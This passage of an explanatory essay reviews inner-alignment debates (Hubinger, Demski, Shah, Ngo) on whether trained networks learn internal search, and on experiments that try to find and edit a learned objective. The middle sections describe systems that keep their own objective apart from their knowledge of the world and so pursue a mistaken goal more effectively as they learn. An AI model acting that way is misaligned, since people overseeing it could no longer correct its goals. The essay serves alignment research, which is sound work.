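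Hubinger argued that a network would learn to learn, even with gradient descent already updating its weights, because gradient descent can use a reward only after the agent has acted. If acting well within an episode requires learning, the network must do that learning itself. One commenter objected that the network would probably still learn internally even if a developer updated the weights after every step. The commenter thought a better explanation was that weights are poorly suited to tracking something like the number of payouts from each lever. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, whereas internal values can change by any amount at once. This fits the very different learning rates that Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured.

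Demski accepted that the experiments were only a small amount of evidence, but argued that adapting to a situation and learning are on the same spectrum. For example, if rain always lasts exactly two days, a network that predicts the weather can store that fact. If long wet spells tend to continue, its predictions will improve with each rainy day, which already looks a little like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the network needs something close to a general learning algorithm. An agent near the simple end of the spectrum can do little that its training did not cover, while an agent near the other end can acquire abilities that nobody tested. Shah found this reasonable. One commenter compared the distinction to the one between warm and hot water, rather than the one between water and ice.

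In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski later proposed to stop classifying systems by whether they use search. Heuristic searches, methods that converge on a solution, and formulae that need no repetition all fall between trying every option and looking up a stored answer. A controller without search is as dangerous as one with it if it pursues a wrong goal equally effectively. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that this would count every competent agent as a mesa-controller. Demski then restricted the term to agents that look beyond the immediate step.

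He also suggested that the decisive property might be whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. If it does, everything it learns about the world makes it better at pursuing that objective, even if the objective is wrong. If it does not, a mistake learned in one situation gives little reason to expect mistakes in the same direction elsewhere.

Shah was right about the lever experiments, since counting payouts is enough to do well in them. The Sokoban results come from the network's internal computation, so they are the kind of evidence he considered missing. They make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning produces only simple responses, though they come from one small network trained on a game that rewards planning. They do not yet meet Demski's later criterion, which requires a separate objective.

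### Can anyone edit a learned objective?

Researchers could change a separate objective. The bridge robot's programmers changed −20 to 2, and the robot acted on the new number the next morning. None of these experiments found an objective in a trained network and changed it as cleanly.

The flight model comes closest. It chooses flights according to its estimate of what the user wants, which acts as a utility function, and Tsvilodub and colleagues changed that estimate without retraining the model. Editing a single place had no effect, so they had to alter eight layers at 33 positions in the text. The model then responded correctly 77% of the time, whereas the explicit assistant would respond correctly every time. In later layers, the researchers could still read the estimate, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation. Finding a number in a layer therefore does not establish that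 the network uses it there. The edit also changed which user the model was serving, but not its trained tendency to serve the user.

Researchers have found the plan in the Sokoban network, but a plan is different from a goal. A new plan changes the route for one level, while the tendency to push boxes onto targets comes from the weights. The weights do not store the 10 points for solving a level as an editable number.

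The transformer that von Oswald and colleagues designed on paper would be easy to edit, because they chose every weight and know what each one does. Reversing the sign of its step size would make it increase its prediction error, much as reversing the scores makes a hand-written chess program play to lose. In a trained network, someone first has to find the corresponding weights, which may be mixed with others that do other things.

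John Wentworth proposed looking for a general search process inside trained networks and directing it towards a goal that people choose. Shah doubted that such a process would exist, because heuristics need less computation and training favours efficiency. One commenter later called this argument ironic, since OpenAI's o-series models do better by using much more computation on each answer. But those models do much of their reasoning in written text, so their success does not show that a search process exists inside the weights.

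Even if researchers find one, a new target changes only how the network chooses among the plans it considers. In a large problem, most of the work is coming up with plans worth considering. If the network's learned heuristics never propose a plan that suits the new target, the edit will not produce one.
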